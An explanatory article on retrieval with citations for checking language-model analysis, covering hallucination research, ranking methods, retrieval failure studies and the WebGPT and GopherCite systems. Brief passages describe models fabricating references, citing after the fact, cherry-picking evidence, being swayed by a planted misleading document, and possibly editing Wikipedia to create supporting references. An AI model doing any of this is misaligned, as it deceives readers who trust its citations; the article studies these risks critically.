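# Retrieval with citations as a way to verify language-model analysis

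## What a citation lets a reader check

Retrieval with citations is a way to make an AI system's writing checkable. The system searches a set of documents, writes an answer from what it finds, and attaches a citation to each claim. A claim is a single statement that someone could find true or false by checking it, and a citation points from the claim to a source, ideally to the exact passage. A reader who doubts the claim can open the passage and compare the two. The method matters most when a serious decision depends on the analysis and nobody has time to repeat the research.

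### Why language models state false things

Language models are programs that produce text, and well-known families include Claude, GPT and Gemini. In pretraining, developers train a model on a vast body of writing, from which it learns which sequences of words are likely. Later, in post-training, they adjust the model so that its replies are useful to people. Neither stage guarantees that a given sentence the model writes is true.

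Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace false statements (hallucinations) to both stages of training. Pretraining teaches patterns, but some facts don't follow any. Models rarely make spelling mistakes because spelling is regular enough to learn, whereas a stranger's birthday can't be inferred from their name. The researchers asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

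Their formal argument compares writing with a simpler job, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Leaving out some correction terms, they prove that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting

A model that cannot distinguish true birthdays from false ones will write false ones, even if its training text contained no errors. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This result applies to models whose probabilities fit their training text well. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be useless.

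Post-training could teach a model to decline when it is unsure, but the incentives mostly favor guessing. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, a 2025 paper, describes how human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so that training on their ratings rewards models for confidently making things up.

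The AA-Omniscience test measures how much guessing remains. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built it at the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The current version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. In the original design the model has no tools, only its memory, and an instruction to answer only if it is confident. A second model grades each reply. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton: "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that expresses uncertainty without giving a figure counts as not attempted. The hallucination rate is then

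incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

or, in words, how often the model gave a wrong answer when it failed to give the right one. In November 2026 the rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort was 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

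The 59% rate leaves out every question the model got right, so the share of all answers that are wrong is much smaller. On the leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 has 79% correct answers and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, so about 12% of its answers were wrong, and it declined or half-answered the other 9%. The same arithmetic for Gemini 4 Argon gives 48% correct, about 2% wrong and about 50% declined or half-answered. Fable answers far more questions correctly, but it also gives one wrong answer for every six or seven right ones. A reader who could tell the right answers from the wrong ones would prefer Fable, but a reader who can't needs some outside means of checking them.

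### Retrieval and limited tool use

Retrieval software searches a collection of documents, selects the passages that best match a question and adds them to the model's input. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the model writes its answer from these passages as well as from what it learned in training. It can therefore use documents that are private or newer than its training.

RAG reduces false statements but does not eliminate them. In 2024 a Google search summary falsely stated that the United States had had one Muslim president, Barack Obama. The system had retrieved a real scholarly chapter whose title posed the idea as a question, and it presented the idea as fact. Kalai and colleagues extend their argument to models with search and retrieval, which makes sense because a model that tends to guess can still do so when a search finds nothing useful.

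A standard RAG system needs an added mechanism to cite its sources, as Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) note in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of 134 papers on linking generated text to evidence. Without that mechanism, an answer may rest on good documents, but the reader has no way to find out which.

One way to supply the mechanism is to give the model tools, which are functions outside the model. The model writes a request in a fixed format, and the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result. "Limited tool use" here means three tools, for searching documents, opening them and quoting from them, much as the early systems WebGPT and GopherCite combined searching with quotation. The model cannot use these tools to change anything, so it cannot send an email, edit a file, run a program or buy anything. Many current agents can do more. For example, in one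 of its tests of office work, Artificial Analysis gives models web search, page fetching and a tool that runs arbitrary commands on a sandboxed computer.

The narrow set of actions limits the damage, since the worst result is usually a bad answer, although a search query sent to the open web can carry a patient's details out of the hospital. It also leaves a short list of queries, opened pages and copied passages that another person can go through and repeat, which is much harder with several hundred commands.

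### Why checking costs less than researching

The main argument for citations is that they save the reader time. Suppose a hospital pharmacist receives a memo containing 40 claims. Researching one claim from scratch means deciding where to look, searching, and weighing several documents against each other, which might take half an hour. If the claim cites a specific passage, the pharmacist can open it, read a few sentences and compare them with the claim in perhaps a minute. Checking all 40 claims would then take 40 minutes instead of 20 hours. These times are invented and the ratio will vary, but a large gap is plausible because the model has already found the passages. Checking a citation also usually takes less expertise. Someone who could never have found the right table in a drug reference can often see that its number differs from the one in the memo.

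Verifiability is how easily a reader can find out whether a claim is backed by its source. It differs from truth, since a false claim can be highly verifiable if it points precisely to a source that contains the same error.

A claim is much easier to verify when its citation points to a specific passage. If the citation points to a 200-page guideline, the reader still has to do most of the work of checking it. Schreieder and colleagues found that 43% of the studies in their survey cited whole documents as evidence, 40% cited paragraphs, and only 12% cited single sentences. They also observe that citations placed directly after a claim let readers check claims one at a time, and that verbatim quotes go further by showing which words are meant to support the claim.

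The argument rests on four premises:

- The passage is real. Models can invent references, and lawyers have filed briefs that cite court cases nobody ever decided.
- The passage is sufficient: it establishes the whole claim, and is not merely about the same subject.
- The source is sound. An accurate quotation from a bad document gives a well-documented falsehood.
- Someone actually reads the passage.

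Some of these premises are easier to check than others. A program can confirm that a verbatim quote is real by matching it against the source text, which takes very little computation. A careful reader who opens the citation will usually notice if the passage is missing or doesn't fully support the claim. The reader is much less likely to notice that the source itself is unsound, because a wrong number in a reference work looks just like a correct one. The reliability of a cited analysis therefore depends mostly on whether readers open the citations and on who chose the documents.

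Some claims also can't be checked against a single cited passage. "No trial has compared these two drugs" has no passage behind it unless an earlier reviewer wrote one. The evidence is a search that found no such trial, so the reader has to judge how well the search was done. "On balance the evidence favours the older drug" may draw on thirty passages, none of which settles it. The work of checking claims like these approaches that of the original research, and they are often the claims a decision depends on.

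### Four properties of a cited claim

Even a good citation leaves much unverified. Suppose a clinical memo about an imaginary drug, tavorine, contains the claim "The maximum daily dose for adults with reduced kidney function is 20 mg", with a citation to a paragraph in the hospital's drug formulary. The claim and its citation could be right or wrong in four respects.

The claim is true if 20 mg is the maximum. It has full support if the cited paragraph by itself establishes every part of it: the drug, the patients, the period and the number. A paragraph that recommended a lower dose for these patients without giving a figure would give partial support. The citation is faithful if the model drew the claim from the formulary rather than finding a matching source afterwards. The claim is complete if the memo leaves out nothing near the cited paragraph that would change what a doctor does with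 the claim.

Any one of the four can fail while the other three hold.

| What fails | How it could happen | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | The formulary contains a misprint, and the real maximum is 10 mg | A second, independent source |
| Support | The paragraph covers only patients over 65; the model stretched it to all adults and happened to be right | Reading the paragraph |
| Faithfulness | The model produced "20 mg" from memory, then searched for a paragraph to match | A record of what the model searched for and wrote, and in what order |
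| Completeness | The next paragraph carries a warning that a common antibiotic doubles the drug's level in the blood, and the memo omits it | Reading on past the paragraph |

From the citation alone, a reader can check only whether the formulary supports the claim. A supported claim is true if the formulary is correct, but the reader has to judge that separately.

Faithfulness matters even when the claim is true and the paragraph supports it, as in the table's example. A model that produces a number first and then looks for evidence will tend to find the source that agrees and pass over the two that don't, and the memo will look the same as if the model had started from the sources. Some systems are designed to write the response first and then retrieve evidence for it. Schreieder and colleagues call this "post-generation" and put 18% of the approaches that use outside sources in that class.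 Such a system can still produce well-supported claims, but its citations are poor evidence of where the claims came from.

### High stakes, and the other way to check

Analysis is high-stakes here when an error would have serious consequences, the reader cannot redo the work, and a particular person has to answer for the result. The tavorine memo meets all three conditions because an error could harm a patient, the ward doctor doesn't have an afternoon to read the literature, and a named clinician signs the prescription.

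Average accuracy is a poor guide in such cases. If a memo makes 50 claims and each independently has a 98% chance of being right, the chance that all 50 are right is about 36% (0.98^50). Most memos of that quality would therefore contain at least one error, and a single wrong dose can harm a patient. A benchmark of legal work that Artificial Analysis made with the legal AI company Harvey is similarly strict. Work that passes every item on the marking scheme still receives no credit if it contains one material hallucination. The person who signs the memo therefore needs to find any wrong claim among the 50, and citations let them do this by briefly comparing each claim with its source.

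The other main way to check an answer is critique, in which a model (the critic) describes what is wrong with the answer for a person or another model to consider. A critic can point out a missing warning or a bad inference that no citation would reveal, but the reader then has to decide whether the critic is right.

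## Choosing the sources and finding the passages

Before a model writes anything, a person chooses the documents it may search, and software then picks the few passages it will read. These two choices determine what the model can cite. Mistakes at this stage are hard to notice later, because the finished memo doesn't show what was left out.

### A curated corpus or the open web

A curated corpus is a fixed set of documents that people have chosen and vetted before the model uses them, such as a hospital's drug formulary or a company's file of current policies. It can be tiny. *Demo* (2025), which compares ways of answering questions about long COVID, includes a corpus of four documents: a clinical guideline and three systematic reviews. The alternative is to let the model search the open web.

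According to *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), a curated corpus lets a service trust its sources but can't cover every question, while web search finds material of uneven quality on almost any question. A gap in the corpus isn't always a drawback, though. If the formulary has no entry for a drug, the system can report that it found nothing, and the pharmacist knows to look elsewhere. A web search for the same drug will nearly always return something, perhaps a seller's page or a forum post.

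The web is usually more current than a curated corpus. Zhen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?*, analyzed about 161,000 citations from four Chinese AI assistants. For questions on fast-moving subjects, the number of cited pages halved with roughly every 39 days of page age. For slow-moving subjects, the halving time was only 68 days. A preference for pages a few weeks old suits a question about a product recall, but it doesn't suit one about settled law, where the best source may be ten years old. A curated corpus is only as current as its last update, so someone has to be responsible for updating it.

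Vetting a corpus takes work at the start, while with the open web that work falls on whoever reads each answer. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and collected 26,266 different cited pages from 7,675 websites. Vetting them all at five minutes a page would take more than a year of full-time work. Knowing the main websites wouldn't help much, since 59% of the sites appeared only once.

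The web also exposes the model to more bad material, because anyone can publish a page, including people who want models to find it. A curated corpus lowers this risk but doesn't remove it. If the formulary has a misprinted dose, every memo that uses the entry will repeat the error.

A curated corpus is the better choice when similar questions keep coming up, recognized authorities have already written the answers, and a mistake would have serious consequences, as with drug doses and internal policies. The open web is better for recent events, unpredictable questions, and finding out what evidence exists. A whitelist, which restricts web search to approved sites, is one option between the two. For a serious decision, it often makes sense to combine both methods by searching the web widely, having a person vet the results, and then letting the model write from the vetted documents alone.

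### How retrieval ranks passages

Retrieval begins by splitting documents into passages. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) split 5.4 million Wikipedia pages into 20.8 million passages of two sentences each. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) used passages of about 150 words. Short passages allow precise citations but lose the surrounding text. A row from a dosing table means little without its column headings, and a warning that follows the dose may end up in a different passage.

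The software then ranks the passages against the question. Keyword ranking does this by matching words, usually with a formula called BM25, which grew out of work at London's City University in the 1980s and 1990s. A passage's score is the sum, over each word in the query, of

IDF × f × (k + 1) ÷ (f + k × (1 − b + b × L ÷ A))

where f is the number of times the word appears in the passage, L is the passage's length and A is the average length of a passage. The constants k and b are usually about 1.2 and 0.75. IDF, or inverse document frequency, measures how rare the word is:

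IDF = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) ÷ (n + 0.5))

Here N is the number of passages in the corpus and n is the number that contain the word.

A passage scores highly if it contains the query's rare words several times and isn't long. Each repetition adds less than the one before. In a passage of average length, a word that appears once counts for 1 × IDF, a word that appears twice counts for about 1.4 × IDF, and no word can count for more than 2.2 × IDF, however often it appears.

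### How a passage drops out

Suppose the hospital's formulary contains 1,000 passages, and a doctor wants to know the maximum dose of tavorine, the imaginary drug from earlier, for a patient with poor kidney function. The software searches for "tavorine maximum dose kidney". "Tavorine" appears in 4 passages, "kidney" in 50, "maximum" in 100 and "dose" in 400, so their IDFs are about 5.4, 3.0, 2.3 and 0.9. Four of the 1,000 passages, all of average length, score as follows.

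| Passage | Query words it contains | BM25 score |
|---|---|---|
| A. Usual dosing of tavorine: adults may take up to 40 mg a day | tavorine (twice), maximum, dose (twice) | 11.0 |
| B. Side effects of tavorine, including kidney stones | tavorine, kidney | 8.4 |
| C. Dosing of a different drug in kidney disease | kidney (twice), maximum, dose (twice) | 7.7 |
| D. "In renal impairment, give no more than 20 mg a day." | none | 0 |

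Passage D has the answer, but it uses "renal impairment" for poor kidney function, and the software cut off its heading, "Tavorine", when it split the page. If the system sends the top three passages to the model, the model reads A, B and C. It may write that the maximum daily dose of tavorine for adults is 40 mg, with a citation to A. The citation is real and fully supports the sentence, but 40 mg is twice the safe dose for this patient.

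The model can't cite D, because D wasn't in its input. Even if it had learned the 20 mg limit in training, it would have no passage to cite for it. It could give a more careful answer, that none of the passages gives a limit for patients with poor kidney function. That's much safer, although the doctor still doesn't know the limit.

Restoring the heading would raise D's score only to 5.4, which would still leave it in fourth place. Sending five passages instead of three, or adding "renal" to the query, might get D included.

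### Searching by meaning, reranking and repeated search

Embeddings are a more general remedy for differences in wording. An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, 768 of them in the model that Pavlíček and colleagues used. Its training places texts with similar meanings close together. The software computes the list for every passage in advance, computes it for each new query, and ranks the passages by the cosine of the angle between the two:

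similarity = (q · d) ÷ (|q| × |d|)

Here q and d are the lists for the query and the passage. "Renal impairment" should be close to "poor kidney function", so passage D would probably rank higher. But embeddings can lose distinctions that keyword ranking keeps, such as those between two drugs with similar names or between 20 mg and 200 mg.

Many systems therefore merge the two rankings. One common method gives a passage 1 ÷ (60 + its rank) points from each list. A passage ranked fifth in both lists gets 2 ÷ 65, or about 0.031. A passage ranked first in one list and missing from the other gets 1 ÷ 61, or about 0.016, so it places lower in the merged list.

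Reranking compares the leading candidates with the query more closely. An embedding model processes the query and the passage separately, whereas a reranker reads them together and can detect how they relate. Reading every passage in the corpus this way would take too long, so the reranker processes only a short list. Pavlíček and colleagues retrieved up to 40 candidates for each search, reranked them, and kept at most eight.

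A language model can also read a list of titles or candidate passages and choose which to open, as in a study of clinical guidelines discussed later. This is even slower, but the model can follow instructions that a ranking formula can't, such as to prefer the section on special patient groups.

An agent searches repeatedly, using each result to choose the next query. Some questions need this. To check whether the founder of Acme was born in France, a system may need three passages: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is a city in France. A search for the original question could easily miss the third passage, which mentions neither Acme nor a founder. Once an agent finds that Mira was born in Alder, it can search for Alder by name.

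### Failing to find the evidence and failing to use it

A system may give a wrong answer because it missed a passage or because it misread one, and the remedies differ. Pavlíček and colleagues separated the two causes by tracking the evidence through every step. They took 293 claims from three fact-checking datasets, two based on Wikipedia and one on real-world claims. The judge model, an open model with 9 billion parameters (small by current standards), read the selected passages and decided whether they supported the claim, refuted it or left it unsettled. They checked each claim against two collections. The small one contained little except the evidence the datasets' annotators had marked. The full one contained all of Wikipedia or, for the real-world claims, large archives of web pages.

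With the small collection, one search found all the evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still misjudged 78 of the 293 claims. One of these was that Labor Day is incapable of honoring workers' contributions. The search found a sentence stating that the holiday honors them, and the judge's written reasoning concluded that the claim was false, but the judge entered "supported" as its verdict. A programmed safeguard found no passage supporting that verdict and changed it to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

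The safeguards also caused errors. One of them double-checked claims about what somebody had said, which it identified by looking for reporting verbs. It flagged "35% of revenue goes to states" because it treated "states" as a verb. Seven of the ten verdicts this safeguard overturned had been right.

With the full collection, accuracy fell from 81% to 62% on one Wikipedia dataset, from 74% to 57% on the other, and from 65% to 36% on the real-world claims. For the system's errors on claims that had evidence, the table shows where the evidence was.

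| Where the marked evidence was | Errors, small collection | Errors, full collection |
|---|---|---|
| Missing from the collection | 0 | 37 |
| In the collection but not retrieved | 0 | 28 |
| Retrieved but dropped during selection | 2 | 3 |
| In front of the judge | 56 | 20 |
| Software failure | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

In the small collection, nearly all the errors were in using the evidence. In the full collection, most occurred when the evidence was missing or not found. The second column needs some care because, for real-world claims in the full collection, the researchers could confirm only that the search had returned a passage from each cited page, which might not be the passage that mattered. All 37 cases of missing evidence are real-world claims.

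On the Wikipedia datasets, the drop in accuracy came almost entirely from claims whose correct answer was "not enough information". The system got 49 of these 65 claims right with the small collection and only 14 with the full one. The small collection had nothing on the subject of 39 of the 65, and the system misjudged only one of those. With all of Wikipedia, it declared 48 of the 65 supported or refuted. The researchers didn't check whether good evidence backed those verdicts, so some of the apparent errors may be faults in the datasets. Still, the result fits the earlier point that a gap in a small corpus can be useful.

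More searching didn't solve the problem. On another 714 Wikipedia claims, an agent that chose its own searches used about nine model calls per claim and scored 54%, compared with 56% for a single search. The agent also returned the complete evidence for fewer claims, 233 out of 488 compared with 309 for the single search. A stronger model would probably search better, but even strong models can become less accurate as they make more tool calls.

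Pagadala and colleagues studied whether search agents open and use the pages they find. They tested two agents, built on the open models Qwen3.5 and Nemotron, on hard research questions that each model had got wrong from memory. In some runs, they put the page containing the answer at the top of the first search results. The agents opened a page with the decisive passage in only 36% to 46% of those runs. In other runs, the researchers put the decisive passage directly into the model's input. Compared with supplying an irrelevant passage, this raised accuracy by 51 percentage points for Qwen3.5 and 22 for Nemotron. With only about 25 questions per model, these figures are imprecise, but both gains are clearly above zero.

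Even then, in 19 of 51 runs, Nemotron had the decisive passage from the start but kept searching until it reached its limit of 20 rounds and returned no answer. In a separate comparison on 100 questions, the researchers increased the number of results per search from five to 20. The agents found 8.6 points more of the answer-bearing documents, but their accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, with a margin of error of more than five points. A team that measured only the share of documents found could therefore overestimate how much the change improved its answers.

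An earlier wrong answer in the conversation can also make a model less accurate. In a larger experiment without search, Pagadala and colleagues gave four models passages containing the right answer, but first inserted the model's own earlier mistake into the conversation. When the mistake appeared as a confident statement by the assistant, Nemotron's accuracy fell by 16 points and the other three models' by two points or less. When a user insisted on the mistake and asked for confirmation, Nemotron's accuracy fell by 33 points and that of the open model gpt-oss by 13, though gpt-oss declined to answer more often than it agreed. People who want a reliable memo are better off leaving their own guesses out of the request, for example by asking "What is the maximum dose?" instead of "Please confirm that the maximum dose is 40 mg."

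To tell these failures apart, someone needs a record of the queries, the results, the pages opened and the exact passages given to the model. If the right document never appeared in the results, the search needs to be improved. If it appeared but the agent didn't open it, better ranking may not help.

### Weak, outdated and machine-written sources

BM25 and embedding similarity don't account for whether a passage is true or when it was written, so a false passage that closely matches the question will outrank a true one that matches it loosely. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) proposes ranking passages partly by how reliable their sources are. Its test collection has 120 health documents, ten of which make false or misleading medical claims in wording close to the test questions.

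Superseded documents are awkward to handle because they were once correct. If a corpus contains both the old and new editions of a guideline, most of their wording and retrieval scores will be the same, and the old edition may even rank first. The surest fix is to remove the old edition. If people still need it for reference, the software can label each edition with its dates and exclude expired ones before ranking.

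A source's general quality is a poor guide to how up to date it is. In *SourceBench*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored 3,996 web pages that 12 AI and search systems returned for 100 questions. A language model graded each page from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including relevance, factual accuracy, freshness and the reputation of the website. Freshness had almost no correlation with any of the other scores, so a reputable and apparently accurate page was hardly more likely to be up to date. This may partly be noise, since the model's grades differed most from human grades on freshness, by 0.9 points on average.

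GPT-5 scored 89 out of 100 overall, and the other systems scored between 78 and 83. The ranking isn't very useful, because these systems are about a year old now and one of the researchers works for GenseeAI, whose own search tool came third. A more useful finding is that accurate, reputable sources aren't always the most relevant ones. GPT-5 had the highest scores for accuracy and reputation, but five of the other systems found pages that answered the question more directly.

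Language models increasingly write the sources themselves. Allaham and Diakopoulos managed to extract the text of 19,154 of the pages in their audit and ran it through Pangram, which detects AI-generated writing. It classified 3,056 of the pages, about 16%, as AI-generated. The share was 28% for Copilot, 15% for Gemini, 9% for Perplexity and 7% for ChatGPT. Of the pages classified as AI-generated, 97% came from outside the 25 most-cited websites.

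The true share may be higher, because Pangram missed about 31% of 105 articles from news sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated. It made no mistakes on the 200 human texts and 200 AI texts that the researchers prepared. Readers are also unlikely to be able to spot such pages from a label. The researchers checked 200 of the flagged pages and found none that said AI had written them.

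The danger of AI-generated text is that it can hide where a claim came from. Suppose a model invents a dose for tavorine and a health website publishes it. A second model can then find the page and cite it as a source for the dose. If other websites copy the dose, there will soon be several pages to cite. AI-generated text isn't necessarily false, and the audit didn't test its accuracy.

### Whether models notice a bad source

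One might hope that a capable model would notice when a source is unreliable. Often it can, if someone asks it to examine that source alone. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested this with statistics that couldn't be right. In one example, an analyst reports from a sample of 2,400 that customer retention is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%. The width of such an interval should be about

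2 × 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 2,400) ≈ 3.5 percentage points

The reported width is 0.06 points, nearly sixty times too narrow. When the six models in the study reviewed this kind of claim alone, they identified the specific flaw at least 95% of the time.

The researchers then put the claim into a workplace message thread in which four sources disagreed, and asked the models for a single estimate. They scored the estimates on a scale where 0 matches the average of the other sources and 1 matches the analyst. Across three subject areas, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.68 when the analyst's statistics were valid and 0.67 when they were impossible. In one thread, the other sources put retention at about 82% and the analyst put it at 49%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the analyst's interval was suspiciously narrow, but still estimated 52% to 55%.

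Asking the models to be careful made little difference. A checklist naming the exact statistical errors to look for did more, but it often led the models to give less weight to valid statistics too. Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompting produces only blanket skepticism. That seems slightly too harsh, since with the checklist GPT-5.4's score fell by 0.22 for impossible statistics and by only 0.04 for valid ones. But writing such a checklist requires knowing the errors in advance. The study also used simulated messages rather than web pages. When the models reviewed claims one at a time, they criticized every valid claim as well, and they rarely caught a subtler error in a marketing example.

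*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in deep research agents, which run many searches on their own and write long reports with citations. Adding a single misleading document to the available sources raised the average share of reports that adopted its false conclusion from zero to more than half. Yet when models with search tools checked the same documents individually, they classified every one as misleading. Telling the agent to verify its evidence and having a second agent recheck the finished report each reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The results of both studies suggest assessing each source separately before the model combines them, although neither study tested this remedy.

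A claim from a bad source can also pass every citation check. Suppose the formulary's 2019 edition allowed 40 mg of tavorine for patients with poor kidney function, and the current edition allows 20 mg. A memo quotes the old edition word for word. A program confirms that the quotation is exact, and a judge model confirms that it fully supports the claim. The pharmacist opens the citation, sees "40 mg" in an official document, and approves the dose. The pharmacist might have looked up the dose if the memo had no citation, but the citation makes the false claim look as if somebody has already checked it.

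## Attaching citations and quotations to claims

After retrieving passages, the system must link each claim in its answer to the passage that supports it. The designer decides whether the system does this before, during or after writing the answer, and how much text each citation points to. Both decisions affect how much work the reader has to do to check the claims.

### Citing before, during or after writing

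The simplest method is to have the model cite as it writes. The software numbers the passages and instructs the model to put a passage number after each claim. This takes one pass, and most capable models can do it from instructions alone. But the model predicts "[2]" the same way it predicts any other text, so nothing guarantees that it used passage 2, or even that passage 2 exists.

A system can also look for sources after the model has written the whole answer. Software compares each sentence with the passages, either by counting shared words or by using an entailment model, a classifier that decides whether one text establishes another. This works even with models that can't cite. However, Qian, Fan and colleagues (2025) point out in *VeriCite* that such matching works poorly when a sentence needs several passages together to support it.

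The model can instead select the relevant sentences first and then write from them. This takes extra steps, and anything the model overlooks during selection will probably be missing from the answer. But each claim starts from a known piece of text, and a pharmacist can check the selected evidence before the model writes the memo. That makes this order a good default for high-stakes work, although it doesn't guarantee good citations by itself.

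### How much text to point to

The table compares four sizes of citation by the work they leave the reader.

| The citation points to | What the reader has to do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A whole document | Find the relevant part, then read it | The reader gives up, or finds the wrong part |
| A passage of about 150 words | Read it and find the sentence that matters | The passage is on the right subject but doesn't establish the claim |
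| One sentence | Compare the sentence with the claim | The sentence depends on a heading or on its neighbors |
| A verbatim quote | Compare the quoted words with the claim | The quote leaves out a qualification |

The formulary's sentence "In renal impairment, give no more than 20 mg a day" doesn't name tavorine, so the reader needs the heading to know which drug it covers. The most useful citation is therefore a short quote with its heading and a link that opens the source at that spot. The reader can quickly compare the quote with the claim and still see the surrounding text.

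A quote also has to be exact, but models sometimes change a word when copying from their input. Software can search the source for the quote and reject it if there is no match, or restrict the model's output so that only exact quotes are possible. Alternatively, the model can give the quote's location, and the software can copy the text. The first two techniques date back to two systems from 2021 and 2022.

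### WebGPT: collecting quotes while browsing

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. At each step, the model received a written summary of the question, the current page and its past actions, and output one command.

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| Search | Sends a query to Bing and shows the results |
| Click on a link | Opens the page |
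| Find in page | Jumps to the next occurrence of some text |
| Quote | Saves an extract from the current page as a reference |
| Scroll, Top, Back | Moves around the page or returns to the last one |
| End: Answer | Stops browsing and starts the answer |
| End: Nonsense or Controversial | Stops without answering |

When WebGPT's model used the "Quote" command, the software looked for the text on the current page, ignoring capitals and spacing. If it found a match, it saved the extract with the page's title and web domain. To quote a long extract, the model could give just its first and last words. Browsing ended when the model chose to stop or reached a limit on the number of actions or the length of its quotes. The model then received the question and the saved quotes, without the pages they came from, and wrote its answer.

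GPT-3 couldn't use the browser without training, so people used it to answer about 6,000 questions, and the model learned to imitate them. Most questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum. People then compared about 21,500 pairs of answers. They didn't research the claims themselves. They judged whether a reliable reference or common knowledge backed each one, along with the answer's usefulness and coherence. From these choices, a second model, the reward model, learned to score answers so that

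chance that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. A one-point lead in score means a predicted 73% chance that raters will prefer that answer. Raters preferred WebGPT's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. For the Reddit comparison, WebGPT's citations were removed to make it fairer.

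Checking a claim against a quote takes time and judgment. Even with the quotes supplied, raters took about ten minutes on average to compare two answers, and they agreed with each other 73% of the time.

WebGPT could only search and follow links. Nakano and colleagues also argued for keeping the tools limited because a model that could fill in web forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference, and training would reward it for doing so.

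### GopherCite: forcing quotes to be exact

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, which DeepMind built from Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model. Software, rather than the model, sent the question to Google and gave GopherCite long extracts from the results. GopherCite then wrote a claim, the title of a document in round brackets and a quote in square brackets, separated by percent signs. The paper calls this format "inline evidence". When asked about Scooby-Doo, for example, GopherCite gave the claim "A Great Dane dog", the title "Scooby-Doo" and a sentence from that article.

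The format marks where a quote begins, and from that point the software allows only words that continue an exact quote from the document. If GopherCite were quoting the formulary and had written "give no more than", it could continue with "20 mg" but not with "40 mg", no matter how much probability the model assigned to "40 mg". Without this constraint, the model quoted perfectly about 75% of the time after its first stage of training.

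An exact quote can still be irrelevant, so people had to teach the model which quotes to choose. Raters judged whether each answer was plausible (a reasonable reply to the question) and supported (the quote was enough to convince them the whole answer was true). The team first trained the model on about 5,000 of Gopher's own answers that raters had approved. They then trained a reward model on about 33,000 rated pairs and used it to improve the model further and to pick the best of many candidate answers.

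The table gives the share of answers that raters found both plausible and supported.

| System | Short factual questions | ELI5 questions |
|---|---|---|
| First answer after initial training | 50% | 36% |
| Best version, answering everything | 80% | 67% |
| Best version, answering about 70% of questions | Over 90% | Over 80% |

The figures of 80% and 67% have margins of error of six or seven points because they come from only 115 factual and 121 ELI5 questions. Human-written answers to the factual questions, with human-chosen evidence, scored 84%. Most of the improvement over the first row came from generating many answers and choosing among them, which suggests that the model could often find a good quote, but not reliably on its first try.

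For the last row, the system replied "I don't know" whenever the reward model's score fell below a threshold. This worked better than using the probability GopherCite assigned to its answer.

Declining to answer also loses some good answers, however. Out of 100 factual questions, answering all of them gives about 80 good answers and 20 bad ones. Answering 70 gives about 63 good and 7 bad, which avoids 13 bad answers but loses 17 good ones. The trade is better on the ELI5 questions, where declining avoids about 19 bad answers and loses 11 good ones. A hospital would accept either trade for a drug dose, since a pharmacist can look up the missing answers, but it would still have to catch the remaining bad ones.

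### Supported answers that are false

Menick and colleagues also tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. Raters judged 59% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22% both truthful and informative. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

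Some of these ratings were too generous, since a slogan isn't evidence about the effects of a drink. But requiring a quote also made the true answer harder to give. Hardly anyone publishes a page stating that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings, so a model that gives the true answer has little to quote. GopherCite correctly answered that people use all of their brains, because articles debunk the myth that they use only 10%.

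WebGPT did better than GopherCite on TruthfulQA, with 75% of its answers true and 54% both true and informative. Nakano and colleagues credit this partly to instructions that favored reliable sources, whereas GopherCite accepted whatever Google returned. The two systems also used different base models and raters, so the comparison is rough. WebGPT still sometimes quoted unreliable pages, and one of its answers stated that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

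Both teams warned about selective evidence. Training that rewards convincing references can teach a model to cherry-pick them, even if most of the evidence points the other way. Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept assumptions built into a question. GopherCite's reward model received only the chosen quote, not the rest of the document, so a quote giving tavorine's dose would have scored the same whether or not the next sentence contained a warning.

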